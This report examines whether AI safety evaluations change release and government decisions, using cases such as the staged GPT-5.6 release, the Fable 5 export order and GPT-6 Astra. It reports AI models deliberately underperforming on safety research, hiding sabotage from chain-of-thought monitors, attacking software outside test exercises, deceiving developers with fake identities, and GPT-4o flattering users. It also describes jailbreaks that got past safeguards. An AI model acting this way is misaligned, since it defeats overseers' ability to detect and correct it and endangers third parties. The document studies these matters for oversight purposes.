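| US | Voluntary testing agreements | Yes, informally | Export licences, on disputed legal grounds |
| EU | Evaluations that a developer cannot refuse | Talks that can end in binding commitments | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| UK | Voluntary testing agreements | Yes, informally | No power specific to advanced models |
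| California | Mandatory reports from developers to the state | Yes, informally | Fines, but no power to block a release |

The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An executive order of June 2, 2026 bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models.

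The EU ties evaluations to legal powers most directly. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2, 2026, so there is little record of how it does so.

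The UK AI Security Institute can publish its findings, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, but it can't stop a model's release. "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that the prime minister wants international principles before a dedicated British bill.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A test result can therefore create a legal obligation if the framework specifies how the developer must respond to it. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

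### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the request on June 24. He spoke the same day to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

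On June 26 OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI described the process more mildly, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

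CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9, 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had approved the launch. A White House official disputed this and told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

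No official has named a test result that prompted the request, but an unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. That comparison probably rests on some evaluation, since OpenAI had called the model competitive with Mythos on a cybersecurity benchmark. In OpenAI's own safety tests against Firefox and Chrome, however, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, and OpenAI placed it below its "Critical" threshold.

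The case does only moderately well on the attribution checks. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. So the government changed how restricted the preview was, and perhaps its length, but may not have been the only reason for having one. OpenAI gave the government's request as its reason, not a finding about the model.

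Other causes were also sufficient. The June 2 order required agencies to build a testing process, which they had not finished. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which must have made a polite request harder to refuse. Altman told staff that going along with the request was the quickest way to a wide release.

The tests during the preview are a better example of evaluation informing a decision. OpenAI said the government supported a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns, which implies that a bad result could have delayed it. The tests confirmed the plan, but they may still have been worth running for the same reasons as any test with a reassuring result. Most customers, including people who defend networks, went without the model for up to 13 days. Outsiders can't weigh that delay against the benefit of the tests,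 because neither the tests nor the standard for passing them is public.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order against Anthropic had a much clearer trigger. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After officials learned of this, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12 requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

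Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It says the Amazon technique got past the classifiers only for requests within that margin and did not give access to the dangerous abilities they are meant to block.

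Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Because of a finding from a safety test, all users of a leading model lost access to it for nearly three weeks, and its safeguards changed.

It is doubtful that this prevented any harm. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere the whole time. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a bypass first demonstrated on an easy task might have worked on harder ones. The government has not published evidence that would resolve the question.

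The government's motives are also disputed. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. The Amazon report explains the timing of the order well, but a company on better terms with the administration might have been allowed to fix the vulnerabilities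 quietly.

The order's legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Export law also fitted the problem badly, because officials were worried about hackers but the law gave them power over foreigners.

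Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The scale would rate how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy to discover. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Agreeing on a scale in advance would make it easier to say which findings justify an order, though developers shouldn't be the only ones to write it.

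### Faults that government testers found

Government testers also influence developers by reporting flaws for them to fix. The clearest examples come from the developers' own accounts. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025), OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, so quickly that the fix is unlikely to have had another cause. But the testers had found the flaws in the released product, so users had already been exposed.

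OpenAI also said that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of them led to fixes. Anthropic described similar work that month in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Testers had found a universal jailbreak, which can get a model to give a wide range of harmful answers, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response.

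These counts of reports and examples of fixes don't show what share of findings the developers acted on, or how many of the flaws their own staff would have found before an attacker did. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, said the science of evaluation was too young to certify a system as safe. It argued that feedback on particular attacks could help developers strengthen their safeguards, but didn't report how often it had.

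Early access alone is weaker evidence that evaluations change government decisions. *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said* (Rozen, 2026) quotes an executive's post saying that OpenAI had given the government the model, but the post mentioned no finding or change. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the government's own testing does not explain the order well.

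### Evaluations of foreign models and purchasing decisions

The American centre also evaluates Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later GLM-5.2. The developers of both models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them, and no government can recall the copies. A bad result could still lead agencies to stop using such a model or warn companies against it.

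These evaluations had little influence on the best-known restrictions on DeepSeek. Australia barred the company's products from government devices in February 2025, months before the American centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models that autumn. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic, the most prominent purchasing decision against an American developer, arose from a dispute over permitted uses. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that agencies buying advanced models require recurring evaluations, incident reports and a fresh assessment whenever performance changes materially. Agencies can write these conditions into their contracts without a new law.

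### How the power to act limits what a test is worth

A test is less useful to a government if the law stops it from acting on most of the results. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a provision overriding some state laws, calling the provision's wording "not precise enough".

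The three invented tests show what a standard like this could do. Suppose a court will block a model only if it is more likely than not to be bad, and 10% of models are bad before testing:

| Result | Chance the model is bad | Enough to justify a hold (above 17%)? | Enough for the court (above 50%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag from test A | 33% | Yes | No |
| Flag from test B | 82% | Yes | Yes |
| Two independent flags from test A | 69% | Yes | Yes |

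A regulator free to act at 17% would choose test A, which is worth 5.4. A regulator who had to persuade this court could not block a model on a single flag from A, so A would be worth nothing for that purpose. B would still be worth 3.82, even though it misses 60% of bad models. The regulator could also run two tests of type A, but their errors would have to be independent, and two teams using similar prompts on the same model would probably make some of the same mistakes.

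Having to show that the risk is imminent may be a greater obstacle than the standard of proof. A dangerous-capability evaluation shows what a model can do, but not when somebody will use it for an attack. Even a perfect test of hacking ability might therefore not satisfy a court without evidence of an actual plot.

One argument for a demanding standard is that the Fable order came without published reasons, and a judge would have made the government produce its evidence. But the standard could vary with the remedy, with a court allowing a short hold on modest evidence and demanding much more for a ban. If a two-week hold on a harmless model meant a loss of 1 instead of 20, the action threshold would be about 1%, and a flag from A would easily justify the hold.

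Secrecy also limits the value of the federal tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished its framework for testing models' hacking ability by its August deadline, and that taking part is voluntary. The White House is not releasing the framework, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Officials have good reason to keep hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. But they could publish how they would respond to each kind of result without revealing the tests, so that outsiders could check whether a result had changed anything.

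Outside auditors may soon be another source of findings. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. An auditor who reports only to the company can only tell it what is wrong. In the invented example, that would not stop a developer who counted only a quarter of the public harm. A prior promise to delay any model the auditor flagged might stop the developer, if breaking that promise would hurt the developer enough.

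## Unfavourable findings that did not stop a release

Seven changed decisions would be a much better record if developers had received eight bad results than if they had received eighty. System cards and outside testers' reports describe some of the bad results that did not stop a release. Releasing may still have been right in those cases, because the developer may have added a safeguard or reasonably judged the finding too weak to act on.

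### What the tests found in GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability. OpenAI reported that in tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer.

Astra's reasoning had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI gave models rules about their chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this much control over its reasoning could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. When researchers told Astra to fail questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with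 nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. That weakens some of its reassuring results. OpenAI decided that Astra was below the Critical level in biology because it scored under the threshold on all four relevant tests, but a model that failed on purpose would also score under the threshold. Nothing suggests that Astra failed these tests on purpose.

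The third finding came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had seen agents leave their assigned tasks before. In July, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

For Astra, AISI simulated a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the result of every action, and OpenAI's hacking classifiers were off. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet. It wrote malicious code and created fake identities to deceive developers, sometimes making legitimate contributions first to build trust. When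 the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside software in 2 of 500 runs.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) adds that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Press coverage of AISI's full report gives higher rates, probably because the report covers different scenarios or counts attacks differently. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports completed attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

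Astra often noted that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went outside their task.

### What OpenAI changed

The Critical rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, and to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow within days. Not every change came from safety tests, though. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face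 break-in, and the monitor it added for customers' agents extended a system it already used internally.

The decline in monitorability led mainly to more research and a promise. OpenAI said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The AI news site Transformer reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch that the company would "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence". Neither statement defines the limit, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a later model had crossed it.

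It is harder to find anything that AISI's simulated attacks changed. None of the three findings stopped the release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the US government had also tested Astra and asked for no changes.

### Whether safeguards were the right response

OpenAI's framework allows it to release a Critical model if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and the company judged that they did. It also argued that Astra behaved better than the model it replaced:

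| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with OpenAI's default rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |

On this view, holding Astra back would have left customers with a less capable model that overstepped more often. OpenAI also stressed that Astra had evaded monitors mostly when told to. Astra seemed unable to hide the long reasoning that complex tasks require. Monitors that could see its actions as well as its reasoning did much better, and in one test they caught every attack. These monitors help less when a model fails deliberately, because a wrong answer looks much the same whether or not the model intended it.

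Transformer called the release irresponsible, arguing that OpenAI knew its best evidence of good behaviour was questionable. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, thought that a fall from a high rate to about zero suggested OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviours without fixing their cause.

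OpenAI has a partial answer to Greenblatt. It says it did not build training exercises to match the planted-target test, and it wrote the test on warnings after Astra had finished training. The drop on the warnings test, from 64% to 19%, also looks more like ordinary improvement than a sudden fall to zero does. But these points don't help much if Astra recognised the tests.

Weaker detection may also explain some of the drop in serious flags on simulated coding tasks, from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra. Suppose every flag was correct and the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious actions, missing about eight. If it caught only 81% of Astra's, it would also have missed about eight. A fairly small loss of monitorability could therefore leave just as many serious actions undetected, even if the model takes fewer of them.

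Some OpenAI staff were worried. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring, feared that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked.

Two months later OpenAI found something close to what Williams had feared. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra had underperformed on safety research and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI's "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research.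 AISI had found no sabotage of safety research before the release. Lost research is a small harm compared with a cyberattack, and OpenAI thought Astra would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. But the monitoring that missed the problem was one of the safeguards OpenAI had relied on when it released the model.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

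Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the favourable results, and it decided to launch. It finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later called the decision to launch a mistake.

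A small trial of this kind was badly suited to finding the fault. People tend to enjoy flattery, so sycophancy could raise a model's score. More users would have made the result more precise but would not have fixed this problem.

OpenAI then said that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could now block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measured results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour is consistent with the new policy, though OpenAI did not say the policy was the reason.

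### Whether reports say what would change the conclusion

Critics of companies' 2025 evaluation reports complained that the companies rarely said what result would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain what score would have shown that a model could give novices that help. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the company's thresholds for biological weapons, but mostly didn't say which tests had led to that conclusion.

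A low score can also reflect a badly run test. When other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

The 2026 system cards are better on biology. OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for Astra, including these three:

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
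| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The first two thresholds are roughly the scores of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the third is the score of the experts' most common answers. Astra passed three of the four tests for "High" capability, and OpenAI treated it as High. Readers can now see how close each result was, and that Astra passes the third test in the table only if its refusals count as successes. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it would have treated Astra as High if it had passed only two tests. It does say that studies of people doing laboratory work might change its conclusion.

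OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests OpenAI used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments", which answers part of the complaint. For hacking, it says only that the tests "inform" the assessment, which leaves more to expert judgement. The Astra card gives no threshold for monitorability, where one would have been most useful in September.

### Why a finding may change nothing

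The best-documented reason that unfavourable findings did not stop a release is the lack of a threshold. OpenAI had not decided before the GPT-4o launch how much flattery was too much, and it has not published how far monitorability would have to fall before it held a model back. Without a threshold, people who want to launch can always argue that a result isn't bad enough.

No public record of these releases shows a company moving a threshold so that it could release a failing model. But companies also change how they score tests, which can have the same effect. Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and later gave its models a single try. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would pass 65% of the time under the first rule and 10% under the second. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, and it is not known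 to have altered a release decision.

Nobody knew whether Astra would do the same in a real system, which is a reason to discount AISI's simulated attacks. But an uncertain result can also lead a developer to act, as when Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4. Whether a developer acts depends on the downsides of acting and on whether it requires proof of danger or proof of safety.

Astra is the clear case of a model released because its developer judged the safeguards sufficient. Its Critical rating changed other decisions, but not the decision to release. Whether OpenAI judged correctly depends on how well the safeguards work, and the outside evidence is stronger on the danger than on the protection. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes hacking tests that AISI later ran with the safeguards disabled.

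Commercial pressure is the hardest reason to document. No company says in its account of these releases that it set aside a bad result to sell a model, and it would have little reason to admit it. The circumstantial evidence is that Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out, and that outside testers now have less time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports one expert's estimate that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get five days. Apollo had three days with Astra. AISI also had limited time, and did not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent. Time pressure can therefore reduce the number of unfavourable findings before anyone has to decide whether to act on them.

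## How to measure changed decisions and how the measure can mislead

The public record rarely shows what a developer would have done without a test result. Researchers could find out more directly by adapting designs that medical researchers use to study diagnostic tests.

| | Randomise which panels see the result | Record the decision before and after | Follow up what people did |
|---|---|---|---|
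| Unit | A review panel | One panel's decision on one case | One test result |
| Outcome | Losses from the panel's final decisions | Whether the second decision is better than the first | Action finished by a set date, counted separately for flags and clear results |
| Main bias | Panels change as they get used to the tool | A first decision that doesn't count may be careless | People might have acted anyway |
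| Realistic sample | About 57 panels with ten mock cases each | About 85 mock cases | About 100 flags |

### Randomising who sees the result

In a random-disclosure trial, researchers test every case but show the results to only some decision-makers. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of 150 pregnant women whose babies seemed to be growing too slowly. All had an ultrasound scan of blood flow in the umbilical artery, but clinicians saw the results for only one group. The researchers strongly urged those clinicians not to admit a woman to hospital for slow growth if her scan was normal. Most of the diagnostic trials described earlier had no such rule, which made a finding of no benefit hard to interpret.

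For an AI version, researchers could give mock release panels ten files each, based on models with and without planted faults, and show a detector's output to half the panels. Suppose panels decide correctly in 60% of cases without the detector and 75% with it. Researchers would need about 300 independent decisions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Decisions by the same panel tend to be alike, and a correlation of 0.1 between them raises the total to about 570 decisions, or 57 panels. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would require nearly 100 panels.

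Nobody could run this trial on frontier releases. A company with six major releases a year would need 50 years to make 300 decisions, and by then the first models and tests would be obsolete. It would also have to hide possible warnings of serious danger from half of its panels. Mock reviews avoid both problems. So do lower-stakes launches, such as giving an existing agent one more software tool, because a company makes many of them and can reverse a mistake. Even for these launches, somebody outside the trial should see every result and be able to stop a launch.

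Academic conferences have shown that large groups of real reviewers will accept randomisation. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which a machine-learning conference assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one. The researchers could compare the two groups on the same work because 940 papers had a review from each. All the reviewers had said they would accept either policy, so they may not be typical. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that another conference, NeurIPS, randomly gave its 2026 reviewers no AI help, open-ended help or structured help.

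Researchers could first try out the case files cheaply on AI reviewers. In *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), three AI reviewers chose one of four decisions for each of 64 pieces of coding work, without knowing which experimental condition it came from. AI reviewers can show that a file is confusing, but they can't replace people in the main trial because they have no launch date to meet.

The main bias comes from repeated use. Reviewers may come to trust a tool too much, start ignoring its alerts, or gradually learn when it is right. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. Randomising each case separately makes the problem worse, because what reviewers learn from cases with the tool affects how they judge cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi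 instead propose giving some reviewers the tool throughout, giving others no tool, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. Researchers would still record the tool's output when it was hidden from reviewers, and could then measure the effects of first seeing the tool, getting used to it, and losing it.

### Changed decisions that were no better

A trial in a Wisconsin court shows why researchers need to measure more than changed decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as the first real-world randomised test of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. A judge decided whether to release each arrested person on a promise to return or demand cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the person's risk of missing court or committing another crime.

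*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared 948 cases in which the judge was shown an AI recommendation with 943 in which the judge was not. Showing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5% but did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. A count of changed decisions would have made the recommendation look useful.

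Accuracy was hard to measure because nobody could see what people given cash bail would have done if the judge had released them on a promise to return to court. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective-labels problem. Developers face it whenever they hold back a launch, but randomisation partly solves it.

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 400 minor launches, half to panels with the tool and half to panels without it. The panels without the tool allow 160 launches, 16 of which cause an incident. The panels with the tool allow 150, 10 of which cause an incident. Both groups should have started with about the same number of bad launches, so the panels with the tool held back six more bad launches and four more good ones. The developer can weigh the benefit of stopping six bad launches against the loss from delaying four good ones, without knowing which were which. With numbers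 this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a real trial would need to be larger.

### Recording the plan and the follow-up

In the before-and-after design, a panel writes down its decision, sees the tool's result, and decides again. The sample can be smaller because this design compares each panel with itself. If a tool corrects 20% of decisions and spoils 5%, about 85 independent cases would probably be enough to detect the improvement.

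Panels may not take their first decision seriously if they know they can change it after seeing the tool's result. The PET registry had a similar weakness, where doctors could record a plan without having to carry it out. Researchers running a mock review could give panels a reason to take the first decision seriously by withholding the result in a random fifth of cases and scoring the panel on that decision. Panels that do see the result might still stick to their first decision to look consistent, which would make the tool seem less useful than it is.

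A developer can also record its plans before a frontier release, since this doesn't require hiding any results. With only a few releases a year, these records would provide case histories rather than statistics, but outsiders would no longer have to reconstruct the earlier plans from press reports.

A panel might order a safeguard that engineers never finish, so researchers should check what people have done by a set date, such as 90 days after the result. With about 100 flags, they could estimate the share that led to finished work to within ten percentage points. If teams add the same safeguard just as often when the test flags nothing, the test probably isn't the reason. Even a large difference between flagged and unflagged systems doesn't prove that the test caused the action, because riskier systems get more flags and also more attention from engineers.

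### A one-page decision record

A developer could keep the information these studies need on one page per evaluation. In this invented example, a deception detector flags suspicious reports by an office agent, and people check them against the agent's logs.

| Entry | Office agent |
|---|---|
| **Filed before the test, February 15** | |
| Decision | Whether to let the agent email customers without a person approving each message |
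| Default | Yes, from March 1 |
| Bad case | The agent misreports its work in more than 1% of real tasks (estimated chance: 5%) |
| Losses | $600,000 from going ahead with a bad agent; $50,000 from delaying a good one |
| Result that would change the default | Six or more confirmed false reports in 300 simulated tasks |
| Planned action | Keep the approval step for a month and fix the fault |
| Who decides | The head of product |
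| **Added afterwards** | |
| Actual result, February 22 | Nine confirmed false reports |
| Actual decision, February 24 | Approval step kept; the head of product gives the test as the reason and reports no other cause |
| Later check, March 31 | Staff find 21 false reports in 1,000 real tasks by the original version, so the delay was right |

With these losses, the action threshold is 50/650, or about 7.7%. Suppose earlier trials showed that this test flags 80% of bad agents and 10% of good ones. A flag then raises the chance that the agent is bad from 5% to about 30%, and a clear result lowers it to about 1%. The expected loss falls from $30,000 without the test to $10,750 with it, so the test is worth $19,250 per launch, minus the cost of running it.

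The later check was possible only because the original version kept working under supervision. If a developer shelves a system completely, the accurate entry may be "unknown". One check is also weak evidence of the test's worth, since about seven in ten flagged agents would turn out to be fine, so the developer needs many records to compare.

### Proposals that ask for part of this record

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues start designing an evaluation by asking who will use it and for what decision. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about insiders, who already know the network. Evaluators can therefore skip testing how well the model researches a target from outside, and test whether it helps an insider move between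 computers undetected. Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on the dangerous level of skill while designing the test, because a dispute is much more damaging once the results are in.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for reporting evaluations, with a checklist based on a review of 52 papers. One item covers which decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger actions such as blocking a release or redesigning the system. Another covers registering thresholds and decision rules before the test. However, not every item became a field on the live platform, which draws mostly on information that is already public and leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. The item on planned actions also doesn't cover what the developer did in the end.

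*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar chain from a risk to a threshold to a decision, such as blocking a system or reducing its autonomy.

Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), researchers from universities and companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, take a more flexible view in *From More to Better*. They argue that every evaluation needs a clear role in decisions but not necessarily a veto. A test of one debugging task can show engineers what to fix in a coding agent. Whether the fault should also block the launch depends on how often users would encounter it and how serious it is. A rare but very damaging failure might justify blocking a launch even if the agent has improved on average.

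They also recommend recording inconclusive and abandoned ideas, since otherwise an organisation mostly remembers its successes. But they disagree about how much paperwork to demand. Some want staff to state their hypotheses in a fixed format before each experiment, while others expect this to produce false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. One compromise is to ask for a few entries and give staff something useful in return, such as an automatic sample-size calculation. The burden on staff is a good reason to keep the decision record to one page.

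### A precedent in code checking

For more than a decade, Google has judged programs that check code for likely bugs by whether engineers act on the warnings. *Tricorder*, a 2015 paper by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, describes the platform that runs these programs. It defines an "effective false positive" as any warning that the user chooses not to act on.

A later article, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, counts a correct warning as an "effective false positive" if the engineer doesn't understand it and does nothing. An incorrect warning doesn't count as one if the engineer still changes the code to make it easier to read. Google tolerates no effective false positives in checks that stop code from compiling, and up to 10% in checks that only add a comment during code review. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and the team disables a checker that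 gets too many complaints until its author improves it.

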